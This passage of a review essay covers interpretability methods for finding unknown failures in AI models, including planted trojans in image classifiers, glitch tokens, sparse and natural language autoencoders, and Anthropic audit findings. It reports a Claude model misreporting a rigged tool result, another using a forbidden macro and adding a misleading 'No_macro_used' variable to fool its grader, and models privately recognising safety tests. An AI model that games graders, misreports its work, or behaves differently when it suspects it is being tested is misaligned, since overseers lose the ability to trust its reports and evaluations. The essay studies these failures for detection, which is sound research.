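# Using interpretability to discover unknown failures in AI models

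## What counts as discovering an unknown failure

Interpretability research develops methods for explaining an AI model's behaviour, mainly by examining the computations inside it. Today's language and image models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts a network's internal settings, called parameters, until its outputs score well on examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, which is why interpretability is needed and why the network's makers can release it with faults they have never seen.

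For each input, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called an activation. The list can contain thousands of numbers, few of which mean much alone, so researchers look for features. A feature is a pattern in the input (a dog's snout in a photograph, say) or a direction in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. A direction is a set of weights, one for each number in the list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gives a total. This total shows how strongly the concept is present only if the direction tracks that concept, and much of the trouble in this field arises because it may not.

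People usually look for faults by running the model on a set of test inputs and scoring the results. *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (Casper, 2023) points out that anything short of deployment is only a proxy for how a system will perform, and that test sets can miss biased or deceptive solutions and even reward them. Suppose someone trains an image classifier to label any picture with a small green star in the corner as a fly. This flaw is a trojan, a planted failure in which a chosen trigger in the input, here the star, causes a chosen wrong output. The classifier can score perfectly on every ordinary photograph, so a tester who has no photographs with green stars will never find the problem this way, but interpretability tools might still reveal it.

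### Casper's test of usefulness

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote the sequence because he thought the tools were mostly failing at this kind of task. One dataset already listed 5,199 interpretability papers, but Casper saw a wide gap between the research and anything engineers could use. Filan (2023), who interviewed Casper that May, asked how anyone knows whether the field is making meaningful progress.

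Casper begins with the example of a researcher who generates an image that strongly excites one unit of an image classifier and sees that the image looks like dogs. At this point, it is only a hypothesis that the unit is a "dog neuron". The researcher would have better evidence after checking that the unit responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, but the unit might still be doing something more complicated that merely correlates with dogs. Casper is satisfied only if the researcher deletes the unit and the network stops recognising dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of picture, while handling everything else as before.

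In "EIS XI: Moving Forward", Casper listed three ways for a tool to show engineering value. It can help people make new predictions about how a system will handle interesting inputs, control the system by changing its parameters, or replace the system with a simpler equivalent reverse-engineered from it. Prediction is the most directly relevant to unknown failures, because those failures occur on inputs nobody has tried.

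The tool must also beat simpler or standard methods, which are called baselines. Casper treats interpretability methods as interchangeable with every other technique for describing, evaluating or debugging a model, and he objects to judging them more leniently just because they are difficult or intellectually attractive. If an engineer can find the same flaw by trying a few hundred prompts, then the tool has to beat that baseline.

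In the comments on the opening post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised the first objection, that useful tools might be missing because a sound plan can need components that do not exist yet. Casper found this plausible but knew of nobody who had worked out such a plan in detail. The researcher Neel Nanda suggested that one missing component might be a solution to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units, so the concepts overlap. Greenblatt also conceded that much of the field relied on a rough feeling that this sort of work has to help, which makes it hard to tell whether the work is on track. His objection is a fair reason to fund early research, but it doesn't justify trusting a tool before it works.

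Casper's view of what understanding means has since become fairly common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also ties understanding to successful prediction or practical use. The survey was written by a large group that includes Casper and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers check their work against a "proxy task", a concrete test that stops them from fooling themselves. One of its examples is working out the hidden goal of a specially prepared model.

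For future work, Casper asked for shared benchmarks on tasks of practical interest. He and his coauthors had just built one, in which people used interpretability tools to rediscover trojans in an image classifier. Using human subjects was slow and expensive, and when they tried replacing them with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, it did much worse. He therefore wanted automated evaluation and inexpensive tools that could run without an expert at every step. Most ambitiously, he asked for a way to translate networks automatically into readable programs. In his account, producing a hypothesis about a network's mechanism is harder than checking one.

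He also wanted researchers to combine tools. Progress in image recognition during the 2010s came from several techniques working together, and he saw little reason to expect a single winning method in interpretability.

Casper ranked tests on real systems above benchmarks. Such tests make it hard to pick flattering examples, and they force a tool to compete with whatever else people use. Finding a verified problem in a real system is also about the best evidence that a tool is valuable. Casper also gave political reasons. The work would bring safety researchers into contact with people who have overlapping concerns, and it might interest regulators in auditing models before release, much as the US drug regulator requires clinical trials. Casper thought the timing was good too, because the public was just getting to know text and image generators.

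### Why an unknown failure is harder evidence

A team that already knows a language model flatters its users has two advantages when it searches inside the model for the cause. It chose which failure to study, perhaps because it expected flattery to be easy to find, and it can try candidate features until one seems to fit, then stop. Someone looking for an unknown failure has to decide which of many thousands of features to examine, spend time on every false lead, and keep searching without any signal that the search is over. A success is therefore much harder to produce by luck or by selection.

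Interpretations can also look convincing without revealing anything about the model. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Sam Marks gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied the technique to a network with random, untrained parameters and got maps that looked just as persuasive. The maps were apparently picking out edges in the image, which requires no insight into the network. Marks also worries about insights that are true but trivial. To guard against both, he suggests using interpretability to solve a problem, even a toy one, that other methods cannot solve under the same conditions.

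Marks's own work shows how hard that standard is to apply. He and his colleagues had to build a classifier that identifies people's professions from short biographies, using labelled examples in which profession and gender always went together. They found units in the model that seemed related to gender, switched them off, and got a classifier that relied less on gender. Casper admired the study because it resembled real debugging, where people may not know in advance what they are looking for. Marks later learned that a much cruder method, deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training on what remains, works about as well. Until someone demonstrates a task where his technique succeeds and the crude method fails, he worries that his technique is "fancy token deletion".

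His follow-up, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, says that if people can readily detect a problem from a model's behaviour, standard machine-learning techniques will handle it better than interpretability. That largely leaves interpretability with problems that are hard to detect from behaviour, including unknown failures.

"Unknown failure" covers several different things, and they call for different checks:

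- **An unknown behaviour** is something the model does on inputs that nobody had thought to try. It is the easiest to verify: run the model on the input and look. The competing method is ordinary testing, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.
- **An unknown cause of a known behaviour** is the reason for a fault that people have already noticed, such as a batch of bad training data or a misleading cue in the input. Here the researcher has to intervene. If the proposed cause is right, removing it should remove the fault and leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone, as with the dog neuron. Rival methods include searching the training data and varying the input.
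- **Unstated reasoning behind an output** is something the model represents internally and never writes down, for instance that the current conversation is a test. The output may look perfectly good. Because there is no visible error to point to, the evidence has to come from changing the internal state and seeing whether behaviour shifts in the way the interpretation predicts. A sceptic will want to know whether simply asking the model, or reading its written reasoning, would have shown the same thing.

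A tool may do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, if a method finds the cause of a strange answer after a user complains, that doesn't show it would have found the answer before the user did.

It also matters whether a failure was planted on purpose or arose naturally from ordinary training. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), for example, describes training a model with a hidden objective and asking teams who did not know the objective to investigate. Because the experimenters know what they planted, they can count misses as well as hits, and they can give the same problem to people with and without a given tool. Planted failures are less realistic, though, since a flaw inserted in a short burst of extra training may leave cleaner traces inside the network than one that developed during ordinary training. Natural failures are the ones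 that matter in the end, but nobody has a list of them, so researchers can't tell how many a tool has missed.

Casper insists on testing with real systems, while Marks thinks a fair contest on an artificial task provides most of the validation. Marks considers it ultimately an empirical question which problems will really arise, though he thinks conceptual arguments can partly substitute for empirical evidence. A fair contest does seem to be enough to confirm that an insight is genuine, but Casper's requirement is hard to avoid for the narrower claim that a tool finds failures in models people use.

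### A scored prediction, and what changed afterwards

In May 2024 Casper put his doubts into numbers. Anthropic was about to publish new work on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and he made ten predictions about what the paper would accomplish. *EIS XIII* (2024) is his verdict. For a prediction with probability *p*, the paper earned 1 − *p* points if it did the thing and lost *p* points if it did not. It did the three things he thought likely:

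| What the paper did | Casper's probability | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments judged by whether the features look right | 99% | +0.01 |
| Edits to the model in convenient, self-chosen cases | 95% | +0.05 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | +0.20 |

The other seven had probabilities between 5% and 25%. They cost it 1.00 in total, and the score came to −0.74.

The rule amounts to counting achievements and subtracting 3.74, the number Casper expected. The resulting score is a weak measure of disappointment, because chance would typically move it by about a point in either direction if the ten outcomes were independent. The list of what the paper did not achieve is more informative. Casper had given it a 25% chance of finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the autoencoder's training data contained, and a 5% chance of doing so for a new bug that the data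 did not contain. In his judgement the paper did neither, at least not in competition with other methods. He praised its "brilliant experiments" but complained of selected examples, and wondered whether the programme was drifting into "safety washing", research that earns a reputation for safety without delivering much of it.

Several commenters thought this too harsh. One argued that it was important to find out whether the method would get better or worse on a large model, which nobody had known, and that outside researchers could run the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment. This is a good argument for the experiment's scientific value, but it doesn't answer Casper's point about discovery, since a method can scale up and still find nothing new. Another commenter asked why the paper's demonstrations of steering, in which researchers changed the model's behaviour by turning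 features up or down, did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that a proper test would fix the list of desired edits first, then see whether the features could produce them and compare the results with existing ways of editing a model. A third commenter looked at a feature for dangerous AI and found text that was clearly about the subject but barely activated the feature. The commenter admitted that the example was hand-picked, but it suggests that an alarm that responds only to strong activations could miss a lot of relevant text.

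By October 2024 Casper was more hopeful, and he sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigour:

1. *Pontification*: researchers look at their results and assert what they mean.
2. *Basic science*: they derive a prediction from an interpretation, usually a simple one, and it comes true.
3. *Streetlight or toy demonstrations*: they accomplish a useful type of task, but in a toy setting or a case they picked for convenience.
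4. *Useful engineering*: they show convincingly that interpretability does a useful task better than other machine-learning techniques.
5. *Net safety benefit*: the tool is useful in a way that reduces risk more than it helps to make AI more capable.

Explaining a known failure in a case the researcher chose belongs in the third tier. Finding an unknown failure that the best ordinary testing misses would belong in the fourth. Casper thought one study had just reached the fourth tier, and he put nothing in the fifth. In that 2023 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing system, and taught them to skilled human players. They had discovered something unknown inside a network, but it was a strength rather than a fault.

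He also made eight new predictions about the next sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He gave a 60% chance that the paper would find and fix a harmful behaviour from the autoencoder's training data in a way that competes with standard methods, and a 15% chance that it would do so for a behaviour convincingly absent from that data. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that "the next paper" is a poor yardstick, because it depends on how a team divides its results into publications, and recommended fixed dates instead. By then Casper also worried that tools good enough to be useful might speed up the development of more capable AI.

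Casper titled the fifteenth instalment, of 17 March 2025, "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability". The title is more favourable than anything in the 2024 verdict, although a proof of concept is still some way short of a tool that engineers would choose over the alternatives. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that success stories were multiplying fast but outsiders' reactions still ranged from scepticism to dismissal. In May 2026, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* a growing concern that much of the work had brought no practical impact. They blamed missing evaluation criteria more than missing methods, which is close to Casper's 2023 diagnosis. That same month, in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee and colleagues (2026) called for interpretability methods to produce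 falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims.

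## Constructing inputs that expose a flaw

Saliency maps are attribution methods, which score each part of an input by how much it influenced the model's output. They can only score what the input contains. Suppose an X-ray classifier has learned to rely on a text tag that one hospital prints on its films. A saliency map may highlight the tag, but only if someone first picks a film that has one.

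In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to the task. They used a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. They counted a model as flawed if adding the planted signal to other images switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time. In the sound models used for comparison, this happened less than 10% of the time.

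When the tag was visible, attribution maps from the flawed bone-age model highlighted it. Their similarity to a perfect map ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where anything above 0.75 is high. But maps from the sound model, which ignored the tag, also highlighted it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence of a flaw.

On films without the tag, the attribution maps of the flawed and sound models had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that nobody would notice the flaw from the maps. These scores support that conclusion only weakly, because the two models' maps did differ. But an ordinary user has no sound copy of the model to compare against, and so could not see the difference.

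Their experiment with 200 people is more convincing. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and only one group knew which spurious signals to look for. With no explanations, the median rating for a flawed model was 4. Among people who didn't know the signals, each of the three kinds of explanation lowered it to 3, which is still not a rejection. Among those who did, only users of TCAV rejected the flawed model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how sensitive a model is to concepts that the user supplies, so it can only test for signals the user already suspects. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this result. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown signals, and according to its subtitle, some of them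 "may be effective".

### Feature synthesis

Feature synthesis constructs a revealing example, so the researcher doesn't have to find one. The researcher first chooses a target, which can be a unit inside the network or an output such as an image classifier's score for "printer". The input starts as random noise. A computer calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the target's value, adjusts all the pixels accordingly, and repeats the process many times.

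An unrestricted search may produce an image that strongly activates the target but looks like static to a person. Researchers therefore constrain the search, for example by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels or by allowing only pictures that an image generator can produce. A recognisable object in the resulting image suggests what the target responds to, but this has to be tested on new images, as with the dog neuron. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that if the picture synthesised for "goldfish" shows only water, the classifier has probably learned to detect the places where goldfish live, and it will mislabel other pictures of water.

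To find a small patch that causes an error when pasted into photographs, the researcher looks for the patch *δ* that maximises:

E[ log *p*(*c* | *A*(*x*, *δ*, *t*)) ] − *λR*(*δ*)

Here *x* is an ordinary photograph, *t* is a random choice of position and distortion, and *A*(*x*, *δ*, *t*) is the photograph with the patch *δ* pasted in that way. The term *p*(*c* | …) is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class *c*. E is the average over many photographs and ways of pasting, which keeps the patch from depending on one position. *R*(*δ*) penalises patches that are hard to recognise, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty.

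### Errors that nobody planted

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used this approach on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In one experiment, they looked for something that would make it classify photocopiers as printers, and began by synthesising patches with that effect. But synthetic patches are often hard to describe, and even a recognisable one may work because of a subtle texture that nobody notices.

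So they searched for real images that would have the same effect. They ran the synthetic patches and 265,457 small natural images through the classifier and compared the activations in the layer just before the output. They took the 300 natural images most similar to the synthetic ones, excluding any that the classifier already rated as likely printers. Then they pasted each of the 300 at random positions into fifty photographs of photocopiers and kept the ten that raised the "printer" score most. The search showed that the network may classify a photocopier as a printer when a picture of a cat is pasted onto it.

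Casper and colleagues call the method SNAFUE, for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings". An adversarial feature is one chosen to cause an error, and an embedding here is the list of activations used for the comparison. SNAFUE only has to try 300 natural images for each pair of classes, although trying every natural image in every photograph would also find such errors.

The test covered 5,000 pairs of classes, matching each class with the five that the network most often confused with it. In 963 pairs, about 19%, the best natural image caused the intended error at least half the time. Of all 50,000 selected images, 6.9% met that threshold, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from real pictures of the target class. Unrelated objects therefore succeeded about two-thirds as often as pieces of the target class.

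Some of the errors suggest biased training data. Adding young children to a picture of a tandem bicycle led the network to classify it as a tricycle, presumably because children and tricycles often appear together. Other errors are stranger, such as the network leaning towards "fiddler crab" when red and orange cars were added. SNAFUE also reproduced all nine hand-designed attacks of this kind that Casper and colleagues knew of from earlier work.

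The method did much worse when the classes had little in common. Casper and colleagues wanted to know whether a car's vision system might fail to detect a pedestrian, so they tried to get pictures of clothing classified as traffic objects, such as fire engines and street signs. Only one of 1,000 natural images worked at least half the time.

These behaviours were unknown, and nobody had planted them in the network. The success rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers selected and scored the patches using the same photographs, and the standard validation set has only fifty per class. A photograph with a square pasted onto it also differs quite a bit from a photograph of a real cat sitting on a photocopier.

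### Rediscovering planted trojans

To count misses as well as hits, Casper and colleagues planted twelve trojans in ResNet-50, a larger classifier, by altering a small fraction of its training images. There were four of each type:

| Type of trojan | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: a small picture pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
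| Style: a texture applied to the whole image | A jellybean texture makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature: an object already in the scene | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

In the first test, 16 attribution methods had an unfair advantage because they were given images that already contained the patch triggers. Even so, most of them struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, beat it consistently.

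The researchers next compared nine feature synthesis tools, seven from earlier research and two of their own, including SNAFUE. Each tool produced ten images per trojan. The researchers showed these images to ten separate groups of 100 people. Nine groups each saw the images from a different tool, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. Participants had to pick each trojan's trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

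No single tool helped people identify trojans more than 50% of the time. The best included SNAFUE and two tools that search with an image generator. Synthesising images for units inside the network worked less well than synthesising them for the output, perhaps because several units together usually represent a trigger. The group that saw results from all the tools did best, but its lead was not statistically significant. This only weakly supports the paper's advice to use a range of methods, although the tools did succeed on different trojans. None of them revealed the style trojans well.

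Multiple choice also makes the task far easier than a real search. The participants knew there was a trigger to find, and the right answer was among the options. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to create unusually strong associations, so real bugs may be harder to find.

They followed the study with a public competition, which ended in March 2024. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* asked entrants to beat a 49% success rate on the same twelve trojans. It also invited them to identify four secret natural-feature triggers by any means, with one guess for each. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Jieun Yun's team set a new record with an improved image generator. Two of the five entries in the second challenge identified all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One came from Yun's team and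 the other from Angus Nicolson of Oxford, whose method uses words instead of synthesised images and ranks concepts by how strongly they affect a class. Another entrant used SNAFUE and identified only the spoon. Style trojans remained hard to identify.

Both winning methods compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Nicolson's looked for concepts that affected only the trojaned network. When a flaw arises from ordinary training, there is usually no clean copy to compare against, so the perfect scores are better evidence of how well these methods find tampering than of how well they find natural failures. Similar competitions have continued in other fields. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes one linked to the European Space Agency, in which entrants had to identify triggers hidden in time-series forecasting models.

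### Glitch tokens in language models

Text is harder to synthesise than images. A language model receives its input as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so a computer can't improve a prompt with the small adjustments that work on pixels. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best methods for recovering planted triggers in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge did about as well as randomly sampled sentences.

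Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were working on this problem when they found one of the best-known examples of a previously unknown failure in language models. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. They used a method they called prompt generation, which searches for prompts that produce a chosen completion by optimising the prompt's embeddings while keeping them close to those of real tokens. To understand the space they were searching, they also grouped the embeddings of the model's tokens into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each.

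The same few odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Rumbelow and Watkins learned little about them from web searches, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. After a second round with ChatGPT, 374 tokens remained that the models couldn't reliably repeat. Rumbelow and Watkins considered about 133 of these "truly weird". GPT-3 answered "You're a jerk" when asked to repeat "StreamerBot".

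They attributed this to the vocabulary coming from a broader scrape of the web than the text used to train the models. Strings from online shops, game logs and Reddit had their own tokens but hardly ever appeared in training, so the models never learned what to do with them.

Luck played a large part in the discovery, which came from inspecting embeddings and not from the synthesised prompts themselves. The pattern that revealed the strange tokens was also unreliable. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins report that these tokens tended to be nearest the centre of all the embeddings in two models and farthest from it in a third. Other people were also noticing the failure without inspecting the model's internals. In a Twitter thread of 2 February 2023, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, users were already inviting one another to make GPT-3 repeat "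 SolidGoldMagikarp".

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched systematically for faulty tokens, which had first been found by accident. Many training procedures shrink a model's parameters slightly at every step. If a token never appears in the training data, nothing counteracts the shrinking, and its embedding ends up close to zero. Land and Bartolo therefore ranked tokens by the size of their embeddings. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, they instead ranked tokens by their similarity to tokens known to be unused. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens and confirmed a token as faulty if the model gave it a probability below 1%.

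They found such tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they could check the explanation directly, and the embedding measures closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training. Prompting with all 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 faulty ones. Prompting with only the 993 tokens that the embedding measures ranked as most suspicious confirmed 175, or 92% of the faults with 2% of the prompts.

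That saves work, but testing every token was still possible because a vocabulary is a finite list. Willison (2025) describes an exploration of two DeepSeek models that found more glitch tokens by simply asking the models to repeat each string. There is no such list to test for failures that depend on a combination of words.

Land and Bartolo also took faulty tokens identified in open models using internal measurements and tried them on OpenAI models that had the same vocabulary but whose parameters they couldn't inspect. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses the sizes of token embeddings in OpenAI's open-weights model to argue that GPT-5's training data included phrases from adult websites. One reader objected that an embedding's size depends on many things and that only a controlled experiment could settle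 the question.

Glitch tokens are still common. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten open models, including recent Qwen and Gemma models, and classified 11.9% to 19.5% of each vocabulary as faulty. They counted a token as faulty if the model couldn't repeat it, spell it or count its characters, which is a much broader definition than Land and Bartolo's. But some of the failures have practical consequences. When asked about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, one model described a game about building forts. It answered correctly when the prompt had a space after "fort".

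Tang and colleagues repaired such tokens by replacing each one with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same text. This fixed 85% of them on average without changing the models' parameters. Because the text stayed the same, the repair is also strong evidence that the tokens themselves caused those failures.

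## Reading a language model's internal states

Because prompts are hard to synthesise, much of the research on language models starts from existing text. Researchers run the model on a conversation, record its activations, and try to work out what the activations represent. They may learn why the model gave a particular answer, or find that it represented something important but didn't mention it. This method doesn't show what the model would do with a prompt that nobody has tried.

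The simplest tool for reading a model's internal states is a probe. Researchers collect the model's activations on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. Like TCAV, a probe is limited because someone has to decide what to look for. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders don't require that decision.

### Sparse autoencoders

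A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of concepts. For each activation *h*, it calculates the strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on of a large number of features. It also has a dictionary containing one direction, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, for each feature. It then rebuilds the activation as:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a fixed offset. Training makes the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero, so the SAE uses only a few dictionary entries for each activation. Training doesn't specify what the entries mean, so researchers label them afterwards, usually by reading the pieces of text that activate each one most strongly.

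An investigator can then take a transcript in which the model did something odd, list the features that were active, and estimate which of them most affected the output. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". If "avoiding suspicion" is active while the model edits a file, the investigator has a reason to check for concealment, even if they hadn't thought of it before. The feature's activation doesn't prove concealment, because the same feature might also respond to a detective story.

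An SAE's dictionary is fixed once training ends, and it can lack a feature for the concept that matters, most likely when that concept is rare in the SAE's training text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit its grader's biases. An SAE trained on general text had a feature for putting chocolate in recipes, one of those biases, but none for exploiting a grader. An SAE also describes activations only as sums of directions, so it may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way.

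### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published an alternative that replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model being studied. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have contained much of the same information.

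The researchers give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder token, then replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation. The reconstructor has fewer layers than the original model because it stops at the layer the activation came from. A simple calculation turns the reconstructor's last activation into the reconstruction.

Training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss:

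*L* = E[ ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² ]

In this formula *h* is the original activation, *z* is the verbalizer's description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. The double bars mean that one takes the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, squares it and adds up the results. E is the average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers convert the loss into a score called the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

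FVE = 1 − *L* / E[ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² ]

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that outputs the average for every description would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the error from always outputting the average.

At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from the middle of a network as input. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut off passages of text at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" when predicting the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

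The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its description lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation more accurately. A penalty discourages large changes in the verbalizer's writing. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the new descriptions. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

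The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the score rose. To look for such codes in the finished NLAs, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

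NLAs also take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A trained NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so using one on a whole transcript is impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Investigators have to choose which parts of a longer transcript to examine, and they can miss a failure if they don't know where it is.

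### What the audits of Claude models found

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The clearest success came from looking for the cause of a behaviour people had already noticed. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model switched to Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" did not seem to cause the switch, since the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

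The researchers found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply long before the switch, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to be persistently guessing the user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples like this.

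The data is much better evidence than the descriptions, because anyone with access can inspect it. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the problem. An engineer might have thought to search for mismatched languages without an NLA, so the tool's contribution is unclear.

In another case, Anthropic's automated behavioural tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored tool results and misreported them. In one example, the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although it had instructions to report results accurately.

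Here the NLA suggested a mechanism for a known behaviour. The model had apparently computed 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. Some descriptions mentioned deception, but only where the model gave the number, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive. They checked the mechanism with an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features affect one another and the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the original question, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. This supports the account of where the answer came from but provides little evidence about deception.

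The Mythos Preview case is an example of unstated reasoning. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which run a stored series of commands. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". According to the NLA's descriptions, the variable was meant to mislead whatever was grading the task. None of that reasoning appeared in what the model wrote.

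A reader of the code could have seen both the broken rule and the false variable. The NLA added a possible motive, which is harder to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the general idea in a toy experiment on Opus 4.6. They asked for a random odd number but said in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did.

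They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor. They subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, then added it to the model's activation at a single token. This made odd answers more common and worked better than adding a random direction, so the description had captured something that affected the model's choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile and apparently couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment also used a different model, so it doesn't establish why Mythos Preview wrote that variable.

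### Unverbalized evaluation awareness

If a model recognises a safety test, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers usually detect such recognition by looking for written remarks such as "this seems to be a test". But a model can represent that it is being tested without mentioning it in its output. This is called unverbalized evaluation awareness.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

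To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They generated a description for each token and used an automated grader to check whether it referred to being tested. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated grader 97% of the time.

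The researchers compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. Among 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the method flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. They treated this rate as an approximate noise floor. Measured awareness of testing was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

The 4% figure is quite uncertain, since two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to nearly 14%. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a method that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would also flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake, if the errors were independent. A result just above 5% would therefore be weak evidence on its own.

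Nobody can observe what the model really believes, so the researchers made three comparisons in which awareness ought to change:

- **Evaluations and ordinary use.** They expected more awareness on evaluations than in ordinary use, and generally found it.
- **Steering.** They calculated the difference between activations for a prompt saying that the model was being tested and for a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this difference to the model's activations increased measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced awareness.
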